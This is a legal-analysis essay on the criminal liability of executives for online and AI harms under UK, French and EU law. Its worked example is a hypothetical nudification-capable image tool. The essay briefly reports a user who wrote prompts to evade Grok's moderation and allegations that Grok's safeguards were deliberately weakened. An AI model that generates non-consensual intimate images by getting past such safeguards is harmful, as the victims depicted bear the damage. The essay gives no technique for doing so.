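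RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* calls this definition "very wide". "Associate" is an unusual word in an officer clause, and the section does not explain it. But courts have read "manager" narrowly in similar clauses, as in *R v Boal*, an appeal by a deputy bookshop manager. A vice-president who controls a product is more likely to qualify than a moderator with "manager" in their job title.

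Section 202 is much stricter than a clause limited to consent and connivance because it also covers neglect. Suppose a chief executive receives a confirmation decision, forwards it to the compliance team and never asks about it again, and the team misses the deadline. The chief executive neither agreed to the failure nor knew about it, but a prosecutor could argue that anyone in that position should have checked.

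Ofcom's order makes this argument easier, because a company can hardly get a clearer prompt to act than a formal decision with a deadline. Still, the chief executive has a good defence if a competent compliance team had reported that the work was on schedule.

### The Irish model

Some MPs wanted executives to face prosecution without any prior order. In January 2023, nearly 50 Conservative backbenchers supported an amendment that would have made breaching the children's safety duties a crime for which senior managers could be imprisoned. The government risked losing the vote, so it offered an offence based on ignoring Ofcom instead. It cited Ireland's Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 as a model.

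In Ireland the regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can give an online service a notice to end a contravention. A company that ignores the notice commits an offence, and its senior managers can be liable too. As in Britain, managers can correct the problem before any crime occurs. The Irish offence applies whichever online safety rule the company broke, whereas the British one covers only the subjects in the table. Irish prosecutors may also find it easier to reach the people responsible, since several of the largest platforms run their European businesses from Dublin.

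The original amendment would have made the threat of prison more immediate. It would also have required executives to judge for themselves whether they had done enough to meet broadly worded duties, such as having "proportionate" systems to protect children, and to risk prosecution if a court disagreed. A confirmation decision specifies what they must do, which is a strong argument for the government's version. However, section 202, the British officer clause, is broader than ministers first suggested. In 2023 they spoke of managers who "consented or connived", but the clause also covers neglect.

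### Intimate images and the 48-hour duty

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, extended the offence to orders about intimate images. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2026), a letter from the Home Office minister to an opposition peer, describes the government's announcement on 19 February that platforms and search engines would have 48 hours after a report to remove intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown. The clause before the House of Lords in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2026), contained this duty but no new offence. Ministers added the offence in April after negotiating with Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for stronger rules.

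Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires platforms to have "proportionate systems and processes" designed to take down a reported image, and any copies they identify, "as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours" after the report. The report must come from the person in the image or someone acting for them. It must include contact details, enough information to find the image, and a declaration that it is made in good faith. The deadline does not apply if the platform considers that the image falls outside the definition or that the sender had no right to make the report. Search engines have an equivalent duty to stop people finding the image.

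Because this is a duty to run a system, a company does not necessarily breach it if one image stays up for 50 hours. Even if the system is very inadequate, nobody commits the new offence until Ofcom has issued a confirmation decision and the company has failed to comply with it.

Politicians and lawyers have described the offence with more emphasis on individuals than the statute gives them. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, told the Lords that "senior executives of the service could be personally criminally liable for the failure" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*). *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists "personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply" among the main changes. A reader might conclude that Parliament had created an offence specifically for executives.

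Section 100 adds subsection (3A) to section 138 of the Online Safety Act. The subsection opens with the same words as the older offences, "A person to whom a confirmation decision is given commits an offence", and that person is the company. It doesn't mention executives. They become liable because the existing officer clause covers every offence in the Act except those in Part 10, and section 138 is in Part 7. Levitt's statement is therefore correct, provided that the prosecutor can prove consent, connivance or neglect. Osborne Clarke's explanation further down the briefing is closer to the statute, although it leaves out the reasonable excuse.

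The offence also covers more than orders about the 48-hour duty, which most descriptions concentrate on. Ofcom must designate an order as an "intimate image content requirement" if it concerns the older duties to prevent users from encountering such images, or to reduce the risk of people using the service to share them. Disobeying an order to change how a platform works, and not just how quickly it answers complaints, could therefore lead to a prosecution. For an AI image tool built into a social network, such orders may matter more than the deadline.

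The definition of the images is narrower, covering only material that amounts to the crime of sharing an intimate image without consent, including a realistic fake. Making a fake image is a different crime, so one that a user generates and keeps falls outside this definition, though other parts of the Act may apply.

### Section 250 and the company's liability

Conversely, section 250 of the same 2026 Act makes a company guilty of a crime that one of its senior managers commits. Parliament introduced this rule in 2023 for a list of economic crimes, such as fraud and false accounting. The law firm CMS explains in its briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that section 250 extended the rule to every offence.

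The company cannot defend itself by showing that it had good procedures for preventing crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). It can be guilty even if it was the victim of the manager's conduct. It is not liable for conduct that takes place wholly outside the United Kingdom, unless it would have committed an offence by doing the same thing itself.

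Section 250 adds little to section 138, and it does not create the direct personal risk for managers that Wilson Browne warned of. A company that fails to comply with Ofcom's order is already guilty in its own right. A manager who blocks compliance did not receive the order, so the manager commits no separate offence that section 250 could attribute to the company.

Section 250 could matter more when the manager commits a different offence under the Online Safety Act. Suppose a platform's head of compliance, who is a senior manager, knowingly gives Ofcom false figures. Section 250 makes the platform guilty of the same offence, and section 202 then appears to make any other officer whose neglect allowed it guilty too. A director could be convicted for failing to notice a colleague's deliberate lie, which is the kind of result the Law Commission objected to. A court might resist this reading,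 but it follows from the wording of the two sections.

### Chatbots outside the Act

None of this helps if Ofcom has no power over the product. The Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines, and some AI chatbots are neither. Osborne Clarke's June briefing sets out three conditions which, if a chatbot meets all of them, leave it outside the Act:

- users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other;
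- it does not search several websites or databases when it answers;
- it does not generate pornographic content.

A companion chatbot that holds private conversations and never searches the web could meet all three. Ofcom then could not issue the order that an executive must disobey to commit the offence, even if the chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide. A chatbot that does search the web may fall under the rules for search engines, but the children's duties listed in section 138 apply only to user-to-user services and sites publishing pornography. A search company can therefore ignore an order about its separate children's duties without committing that offence.

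Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, but it places no duty on any chatbot until they do. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) was therefore premature in reporting, the week the Act became law, that "AI chatbots, like X’s Grok, are required to protect users from illegal content". X already has duties for what people post on its network, including images from Grok, but a stand-alone chatbot may have none.

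The power lets ministers apply the duties on illegal content to any internet service capable of generating AI content, wherever the company is based, and give Ofcom its usual powers to investigate and fine. They can also amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act for these purposes, which seems wide enough to bring chatbot companies within section 138.

But the regulations can cover only illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI services for serious listed crimes. They could apply to a chatbot that produces child abuse images or unlawfully encourages suicide. Ministers could not use this power to regulate a chatbot merely because its legal conversations are bad for children. An executive could therefore be prosecuted for defying an order about a companion chatbot's illegal output, but not one about a design that makes lonely teenagers dependent on it.

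Ministers do not appear to have made the regulations yet. On 9 November 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) still described the inclusion of AI services as a plan. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December unless they publish draft regulations first. Both Houses would then have to approve the draft.

### A threat to device makers

In June 2026 the government also threatened to extend personal liability beyond online services, to executives of companies that make phones and tablets. This was part of a plan to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their devices. The government gave the industry three months to explain how it would do this.

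On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state responsible for online safety, told MPs that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments", including blocking nude images on children's devices instead of only blurring them, but that the proposals still did not match the scale of the problem. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that the government promised new legislation requiring major technology companies to build protections into devices, but would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first.

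Nandy's statement did not mention liability for executives. The threat of liability may return in the bill, but in September the government had promised only duties on companies. A device maker that supplies only the phone and its operating system does not run a social network or search engine, so Parliament would probably have to create both the duty and the offence of ignoring it.

### Ofcom's enforcement record

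Ofcom has fined companies regularly but has collected little of the money. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines against 11 providers by 6 October 2026, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, about 2% of the amount fined. Most of the early cases involved small services based overseas, where fines are harder to collect.

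No prosecution of an executive under section 202 seems to have been reported by early December 2026. The duties are fairly new. Those on illegal content took effect in March 2025, those on age checks for pornography in July 2025, and the intimate-image offence only in June 2026. A prosecutor also needs a company that still hasn't complied after an investigation, a provisional notice and a final order, and most companies have reasons to comply sooner.

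In September 2026, for example, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a demand for information (Ofcom, 2026). By the time Ofcom announced the fines, the site had introduced checks. The provider had broken the law, but it had not defied a final order to introduce them. Under section 199, the £30,000 fine also ruled out prosecuting any senior manager whom the company had named as responsible for answering that demand.

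Large platforms risk more by openly defying Ofcom, since it can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue and they usually have assets in Britain. They can also afford to fight in court. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about their content moderation and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. A company that loses such a case and then hands over the data has delayed the regulator without exposing its managers to prosecution.

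The absence of prosecutions could mean that executives take the threat seriously and obey, or that they don't expect Ofcom to get far enough to carry it out. Smith reports that supporters of the Act complain that enforcement is a "paper tiger" and that Ofcom is too cautious. Ofcom answers that it must gather evidence, respect human rights and hear companies' objections before it decides. Those safeguards slow down every case, but they also make it fair to imprison someone for ignoring its decision.

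Griffiths suggests that Parliament might let Ofcom require interim action in urgent cases, before it finishes an investigation. This could shorten the period in which a company can cause harm without risking a criminal charge. Parliament would have to decide whether ignoring such an order should also be a crime, and executives could reasonably object to being prosecuted over a breach that Ofcom had not yet proved.

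### Applying the offence to the image tool

The vice-president's risk of liability under the Online Safety Act depends first on where people use the tool. Suppose it is a stand-alone app that turns a photograph into a fake nude and shows the result only to the user who asked for it. Nobody shares anything on the app, so it is not a user-to-user service. But because it generates pornographic content, Ofcom could require it to check users' ages. If the company ignored a final order to introduce age checks, it would commit an offence, and the vice-president might too. The order would keep children from using the app, but adults could still make fake nudes of people without their consent.

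If the same company builds the tool into its own social network, Ofcom has more power over it. A close parallel is the investigation into X and Grok that Ofcom opened in January 2026 after widespread reports of sexual deepfakes of adults and children. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

Suppose a similar investigation takes nine months, and users try a million times a month to undress people in photographs with the tool. At a 3% success rate, the tool produces about 270,000 fake nudes before Ofcom issues its confirmation decision, which orders the company to install a working filter within 28 days. If the company does so on the 27th day, neither it nor the vice-president has committed an offence under section 138. Ofcom can still fine the company for the earlier breach.

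If the company misses the deadline without a reasonable excuse, the vice-president faces a much greater risk of criminal liability. Telling the engineers not to change the tool until after an important product launch would be strong evidence of consent. The vice-president might argue that no filter could work in time, but an internal memo describing a filter that did would seriously weaken that argument.

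A vice-president responsible for carrying out the order could not safely ignore it either. Under section 202, a manager may be guilty because they failed to read Ofcom's decision, whereas in *R v Rose* the optometrist's failure to look helped the defence.

The result would be different if the AI company only supplied the tool to another company's social network. Ofcom would normally send its order to that company, as the provider of the service. The vice-president is not an officer of that company, so section 202 would not apply to them, even if they were the only person who could have fixed the tool.

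## Complicity in users' crimes: the French cases

In France, an executive can face a criminal investigation over illegal content without first disobeying a regulator, and prosecutors don't need a law about AI. They rely mainly on complicity, a general rule much older than the internet, and on several offences concerning platforms, images and speech. They have used these against Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, and are trying to use them against Elon Musk, but no court has tried either man.

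### Complicity and the specific offences

Under article 121-7 of the Penal Code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit a crime, or who gets that person to commit it by means such as orders, threats or abuse of authority. The accomplice faces the same maximum penalty as the main offender. The prosecutor must show that somebody committed the main offence, but does not have to convict or identify that person, who could be an anonymous user who posted illegal images.

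An accomplice must know what kind of crime they are helping with but need not want it to happen. France's highest criminal court confirmed this in 2021 in the case of Lafarge, a cement company that prosecutors accuse of paying Islamic State and other armed groups to keep its Syrian factory open. It held that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with an exclusively criminal purpose could be complicity in crimes against humanity, even if the company only wanted to stay in business.

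By that reasoning, a technology executive cannot escape liability just by showing that growth was their only motive. But most people on a large platform use it lawfully, so knowing that some users commit crimes is much weaker evidence of complicity than knowingly paying Islamic State. English law is more favourable to defendants because it requires an accomplice to intend to assist the crime.

French law also has limits that favour executives. Complicity normally requires an act, and courts convict someone for standing by only in unusual cases, such as when that person had a duty to stop the crime. Recklessness is not enough, because offences of this seriousness require intent unless the statute provides otherwise.

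The penalties for the main offences in the two cases vary widely:

| Offence | Mental element | Maximum penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity (articles 121-6 and 121-7) | Knowing that one is helping the crime | The same as for the main offence |
| Running a platform that enables illegal transactions (article 323-3-2) | Knowingly allowing them | Five years and €150,000 as enacted in 2023; ten years and €500,000 for an organised group |
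| Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent (article 226-8-1) | Intent | Two years and €60,000; three years and €75,000 if shared online |
| Possessing child abuse images (article 227-23) | Intent | Five years and €75,000 |
| Distributing child abuse images (article 227-23) | Intent | Five years and €75,000; seven years and €100,000 if shared with the public online; ten years and €500,000 for an organised group |
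| Denying Nazi crimes against humanity (press law of 1881, article 24 bis) | Intent | One year and €45,000 |
| Distorting a data-processing system (article 323-2) | Intent | Five years and €150,000; ten years and €300,000 for an organised group |

Parliament created the platform offence in January 2023, largely to deal with dark-web markets. As enacted, it covers anyone who provides an online platform and knowingly lets people use it to transfer obviously illegal products, content or services. It applies only if the provider also restricted the platform to users of anonymising tools or broke certain legal duties, such as keeping data that identify users and giving that data to the courts. A founder who ignores police requests is therefore more exposed than one who answers them, even if users sell the same drugs on both platforms.

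An "organised group" is a group formed, or an arrangement made, to prepare an offence. The allegation raises the maximum sentence and can let police hold a suspect for up to 96 hours. Defence lawyers can reasonably object that a social network's management was not set up to distribute child abuse images.

### What each stage of a French case establishes

A case usually begins with a preliminary inquiry, which the prosecutor directs and the police carry out. Opening one shows only that the prosecutor thought a complaint worth checking. Investigators may invite a suspect to a voluntary interview, which the suspect can leave at any time. Missing the interview is not a crime and is not evidence of guilt. Police custody is compulsory and requires plausible grounds for suspecting the person of an offence that carries a prison sentence.

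In a complex case, the prosecutor can open a judicial investigation, which puts an investigating judge in charge. The judge is independent of the prosecutor and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The prosecutor can open the investigation against persons unknown, so its opening does not mean that any particular person is a suspect.

Only the judge can place someone under formal investigation. The judge needs serious or consistent evidence against them and must normally hear them first. The suspect's lawyers can then read the case file and ask for further inquiries, while the judge can require bail or forbid travel. If the evidence is weaker, the judge can make the person an "assisted witness", who has a lawyer but does not face those restrictions. Judicial investigations can last years before judges send the case to trial or drop it, as Brussels Signal (2024) noted when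 Durov's case began.

At the end of the investigation, the judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. If the case goes to trial, the court decides whether the defendant is guilty, and a convicted defendant can appeal.

### Telegram and Pavel Durov

Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into Telegram on 8 July 2024, against persons unknown. Police arrested Durov at Le Bourget airport on 24 August, and the Paris Public Prosecutor's Office (2024) published a list of 12 suspected offences two days later. Six involved complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions, possessing child abuse images, distributing them, dealing drugs, supplying hacking tools, and committing organised fraud.

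The other six charges included money laundering, supplying encryption tools without the required declarations, and refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful interceptions. The refusal charge avoids much of the difficulty of proving complicity because it concerns the company's own conduct. Durov could have known that Telegram was refusing investigators' requests without knowing about any drug deal. A long record of refusals might also support the complicity charges if he learned from the requests what users were doing.

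On 28 August, investigating judges placed Durov under formal investigation. They set bail at €5 million, ordered him to report to the police twice a week and banned him from leaving France.

Durov's lawyer, David-Olivier Kaminski, called it "totally absurd" that the head of a social network could be involved in crimes that did not concern him (The Pak Banker, 2024). Kaminski is right that French law punishes people only for their own conduct, but Durov runs Telegram and may well have made the decisions about moderation and police requests himself. Prosecutors would need evidence of who made those decisions and what that person knew, and the case file is not public.

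When the judges first questioned Durov, in December 2024, he acknowledged a growing criminal presence on Telegram and promised stronger moderation, according to NDTV. This helps the prosecution only a little, because it shows what he knew four months after his arrest, when the judges had already told him what they suspected. He has denied creating the service for criminals. After his third session, in July 2025, his lawyers said his explanations had shown the "inanity" of the case, according to eNCA's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app*. The article also reported that Telegram had cooperated better with French investigators since the arrest.

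The judges gradually relaxed the restrictions. From July 2025, Durov could spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, where Telegram is based. On 10 November, the judges removed the travel ban and the police check-ins, according to Bloomberg Law's *Telegram CEO's French Travel Ban Fully Lifted By Investigators* (2025). A judicial source attributed this to his compliance with the conditions, so the decision is little indication of how strong the evidence is.

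Durov remains under formal investigation. His lawyers dispute the legality of the inquiry, want the judges to change his status to assisted witness, and have asked for a ruling from the EU's highest court, according to Particle.news' *French Court Lifts Travel Ban on Telegram Founder Pavel Durov*. The judges questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, for about six hours. His lawyers said that nothing had confirmed the accusations after almost two years, according to KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте*. As of early December 2026, there seemed to be no report that the judges had sent him to trial or dropped the case.

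### X, from its algorithm to Grok

The case against X began on 12 January 2025, when Paris prosecutors received two reports, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official, alleging that the platform's recommendation algorithm served foreign interference. According to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026), the member of parliament was Éric Bothorel, from President Macron's party, and his complaint also mentioned Musk's personal interventions in running the platform. In July the prosecutors assigned the inquiry to the gendarmerie and said it was aimed at individuals as well as the company (Parquet de Paris, 2025).

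The two offences it named then were altering the operation of a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data, both as an organised group. Prosecutors normally use these computer-crime offences against hackers. X can argue that a company does not distort its own system by changing how it ranks posts. The prosecutors may reply that the statute does not exempt the system's owner, but the courts have yet to settle how far it applies to owners.

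The case grew to include Grok in November 2025, after it posted messages in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights group, describes its complaint about one of these posts in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026). Prosecutors added the sexual deepfakes in early January 2026, after users had asked Grok over the holidays to undress women and children in photographs. X announced on 14 January that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Hendrix records that later investigations found the restrictions did not fully work.

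Gendarmes searched X's Paris offices on 3 February with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Parquet de Paris (2026) invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the platform's managers "in fact and in law" at the relevant time. X called the search staged and the allegations baseless.

In March, the prosecutors also alerted the American authorities to a more serious suspicion, that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing, according to Fortune (2026). Evidence of this would greatly strengthen the case on intent, because a person who stirred up the controversy for profit would have wanted the images to spread. The prosecutors have published no such evidence, and the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help with the inquiry.

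Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came to the interviews. The prosecutors said this would not stop them, and on 6 May they opened a judicial investigation. The Parquet de Paris (2026) announced it the next day and asked the investigating judges to place five parties under formal investigation: Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp. If those summoned do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

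The May announcement added three offences to February's list: unlawfully collecting personal data, failing to secure it, and violating the secrecy of correspondence. It did not divide the offences among the five parties. This matters particularly for Yaccarino, who left X in July 2025, four months before the Holocaust-denial inquiry and about five months before the wave of deepfakes. Prosecutors will struggle to connect her with the Holocaust denial or the deepfakes unless they find earlier examples, or decisions she made that led to the later ones. The charges concerning the algorithm, data and child abuse images could cover her time in charge.

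The judges do not seem to have ruled on the request by early December 2026. They have no fixed deadline, and they may want to examine the evidence first. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offences. X would then lose the hosting exemption and could face heavier sanctions.

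### The defences

Musk and X have mainly attacked the prosecutors' motives. In July 2025, X accused them of "distorting French law in order to serve a political agenda", and Musk later described the search as a "political attack". Bothorel belongs to the governing party, which gives this accusation some basis. French prosecutors are also less independent than judges because they answer to the justice minister, although since 2013 the minister has been barred from instructing them in individual cases. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Moulin v France* (2010) that prosecutors were not independent enough to decide on a person's detention.

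The prosecutors answer that they acted on reports from outside, want to protect victims and must apply French law to any platform operating in France. A better answer is that the investigating judges now make the decision. A political motive would not make Musk innocent, but it would be a good reason for independent judges to check the evidence.

X can also fairly object to prosecutors using the threat of a criminal record to negotiate how a platform works. In February the prosecutors said they were taking a "constructive" approach to make X comply with French law, and they invited the executives to explain what changes they planned. Ofcom does something similar in Britain, but it must tell a company exactly what to change before anyone risks prison.

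X also says the case restricts free speech. This argument has little chance against the Holocaust denial charge, since France's Constitutional Council upheld the offence in 2016. It is stronger against the algorithm charge, because deciding which posts to promote is close to what a newspaper editor does.

French prosecutors and campaign groups had earlier pursued Timothy Koogle, Yahoo's former chief executive, because the company's American site allowed people to auction Nazi memorabilia. A Paris court acquitted him in 2003, and an appeal court agreed two years later. The judges found that letting people sell such objects did not amount to justifying Nazi crimes, as the offence required. Musk's lawyers could likewise argue that the allegations about the algorithm do not meet the requirements of the offence.

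### The user as the author

A third defence is that the user is to blame. In July 2026, xAI sued one of its own users for the first time, in a federal court in Texas. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) describes the complaint against a South Carolina man already facing charges of sexually exploiting children. According to xAI, he opened several accounts under false names, wrote prompts designed to evade Grok's moderation, and turned ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, an article on the French site Developpez, interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool, so that users alone would be responsible for what they make.

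If xAI's account is true, it would help the defence on that user's images, because an executive can hardly have knowingly assisted someone who had to use deception to get past the company's safeguards.

However, blaming the user works badly as a general defence to complicity, because complicity requires a guilty main offender. If xAI proved that a user committed the crime, it would establish the first thing a French prosecutor needs to show. The dispute would then be about whether an executive knowingly helped.

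Virginia and Oregon give a very different account of Grok's safeguards in lawsuits they filed in November 2026 against X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. They allege that Grok's designers deliberately kept its safeguards weak to attract users to a product that was behind its competitors. The complaints cite internal safety instructions to presume good faith and not to assume that the words "teenage" and "girl" refer to a minor, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired report.

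These are allegations in lawsuits against companies, and no court has ruled on them. But written instructions would be valuable to the Paris judges if there were proof of who approved them. Managers who deliberately weaken a filter help the users who benefit from it, while a user who gets past a serious filter acts largely alone.

### Who took the decisions

Even if the companies are guilty, Musk can say, as Durov does, that he had no personal part in the offences. In French law, as in English law, a company's guilt does not make every manager guilty. Under article 121-2, a company is guilty when one of its organs or representatives commits an offence on its behalf.

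France has a rule that makes the head of a business liable for some breaches by employees, mostly of workplace safety and similar regulations. A head who took no part in the breach can avoid liability by proving that they had delegated the matter to someone with the necessary skill, authority and resources. The rule doesn't remove the requirement of intent for the offences in the Grok case.

The prosecutors' summons described Musk and Yaccarino as the platform's managers, which explains why investigators wanted to question them. But the judges would also need evidence of what each one did, such as ordering a filter loosened or refusing to fix it after a warning. Quartz (2026) reports an allegation that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. If Musk personally knew, the prosecutors would have much of the mental element, but they would still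 have to show what he did to help the users.

Reuters reported on 3 January 2026 that Grok was producing a flood of nearly nude images of real people, and X announced its restrictions 11 days later, on 14 January. X's leaders would struggle to claim that they knew nothing about the images during those 11 days. For the period after that, they can cite the restrictions as evidence that they wanted the abuse to stop, unless they knew that the restrictions were failing.

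### When the company's own model produces the content

Telegram carries messages that its users write, but Grok generates text and images itself. The prosecutors' list partly reflects this difference. In both February and May, they used the word "complicity" only for the child abuse images. They listed the sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial as offences in their own right, which leaves room to argue that the companies or their managers committed them directly.

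This approach has some merit for the deepfakes. Article 226-8-1 punishes showing the image to the public or to another person, expressly including algorithm-generated images. Grok has its own account on X. When a user asked it in a public conversation to alter a photograph, it posted the result as a public reply, so the company's account published the image. X can answer that the user caused the publication by asking for it in public. That is a reason to prosecute the user as well, but it does not clearly excuse a company that built the tool to publish whatever it made.

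Complicity in Holocaust denial is more difficult to establish. If a user asked a neutral question and Grok replied with denial, the user committed no crime, and an executive cannot be an accomplice to a crime that nobody committed. The prosecutors would have to find a person who intended the denial, and probably nobody at xAI did.

French media law offers one possible way around this, because it can hold a publication's director responsible for a message fixed in advance, such as a newspaper article. But a model generates its reply seconds before it appears, so it is doubtful that the reply counts as fixed in advance. The prosecutors' wording, that Grok "facilitated" the denial, does not identify who committed the offence.

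The company's authorship of the content weakens the hosting exemption and may remove the need for a guilty user, but it does not prove that any particular executive intended the result.

### Applying complicity to the image tool

Suppose the vice-president who approved the image tool works in France, and users post online one in ten of the 30,000 fake nudes it produces each month. Those users commit 3,000 offences of sharing a deepfake each month. The images they don't post probably fall outside article 226-8-1, although a prosecutor could argue that the tool shows each one to "another person", namely the user.

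At launch, the vice-president has helped future offenders by approving the tool, and knows from the test that it can produce such images. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the vice-president knew people would use it to commit this crime, not just that they might. The 3% result alone probably wouldn't prove this for a tool that most people use to edit holiday photographs.

After a month of complaints from victims, the vice-president knows that the crimes are happening. Leaving the tool online might count as mere inaction, but rejecting a filter because it would reduce the number of users is an act, and so is approving an update that keeps the feature. The commercial motive would be no defence under *Lafarge*.

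The maximum sentence would be three years in prison, however many images users shared, because French courts do not add up the maximum prison terms for several offences in the same case. If users shared images of children with the public, the maximum would rise to seven years. The 2023 platform offence is less likely to apply, because a stand-alone editing app is not an online platform, and a social network could be covered only if it restricted itself to anonymous connections or breached the relevant legal duties.

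Unlike an order from Ofcom, French complicity law sets no deadline for fixing the problem. Adding a filter later does not undo complicity in images that users have already shared, though prosecutors who say they want compliance might then decide not to pursue the case. Complicity also does not depend on the vice-president's position in the company that runs the platform, so the vice-president could still be an accomplice to users' crimes if the AI company only supplied the tool to someone else's social network.

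## What European Union law requires and what it leaves to member states

France is investigating Pavel Durov and Elon Musk under its own criminal law, because EU law gives prosecutors little to charge an executive with. No EU regulation makes a manager guilty of a crime for harm done by the company's AI system. Regulators enforce the two main technology laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, with administrative fines, which almost always fall on companies. EU law reaches individuals mostly by requiring member states to change their own laws.

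### Fines on companies

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to how risky they are. The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries and puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101* lists the AI Act's three maximum fines for violations involving AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives the separate maximum for developers of general-purpose models.

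| Breach | Maximum fine | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying or using a banned AI system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | AI Act, article 99(3) |
| Breaking most other rules on AI systems | €15 million or 3% | AI Act, article 99(4) |
| Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | AI Act, article 99(5) |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% | AI Act, article 101 |
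| Breaking the duties of an online service | 6% | Digital Services Act, articles 52 and 74 |
| Giving incorrect or misleading information about an online service | 1% | Digital Services Act, articles 52 and 74 |

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a large company. For a small company the maximum is the lower of the two, so a nudification site with an annual turnover of €1 million could pay at most €70,000. That may not worry an operator who can close one site and open another.

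The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and AI built into the largest platforms. If a company ignores its orders, the office can demand daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, but it cannot prosecute anyone. In Britain, by contrast, a company that defies certain final orders from Ofcom commits a crime, and its managers may be guilty too.

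EU rules on damages do not expose executives to criminal punishment either. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove civil claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defects.

### Why the EU leaves punishment to its members

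Member states have kept control of most criminal law. Under article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU can set minimum rules on crimes and sentences only through directives, which each state must turn into national law. It can do this for a list of especially serious cross-border crimes, including computer crime and the sexual exploitation of women and children, or where criminal penalties are essential to making an existing EU policy work. The AI Act was not a suitable place to create crimes because it is a regulation, which applies directly in every state, and its main purpose is to keep a single market for AI products.

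Adding to the treaty's list requires a unanimous vote of the member states' governments. In April 2026 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether cyberbullying is a "particularly serious crime with a cross-border dimension", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts a resolution to toughen and harmonise sanctions*. The phrase comes almost word for word from article 83, so the request was a first step towards an EU-wide offence.

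A single European rule for executives also faces a practical obstacle. A British officer clause makes a director guilty of the company's offence. In Germany, companies cannot commit crimes, only regulatory offences, so under a criminal clause of that kind there would be no company crime for the director to be guilty of.

### The ban on nudification apps

The AI Act originally had no ban aimed at sexual deepfakes. The Commission concluded that the Act's bans on manipulative and exploitative systems could not cover them. Parliament and the member states then added a specific ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

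The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material. A supplier of an ordinary image editor can also break it if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the editor lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

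The image tool in the running example was not built to undress people, but the company's own test showed that 3% of attempts to use it that way succeeded. That is good evidence that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible. The dispute would then be about the safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, these should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, and the company should respond when users find ways around them. The regulation sets no acceptable failure rate. A filter that cut the rate from 3% to 0.01% would still let through 100 images in a million attempts, and a regulator might accept that if nobody knew how to do better.

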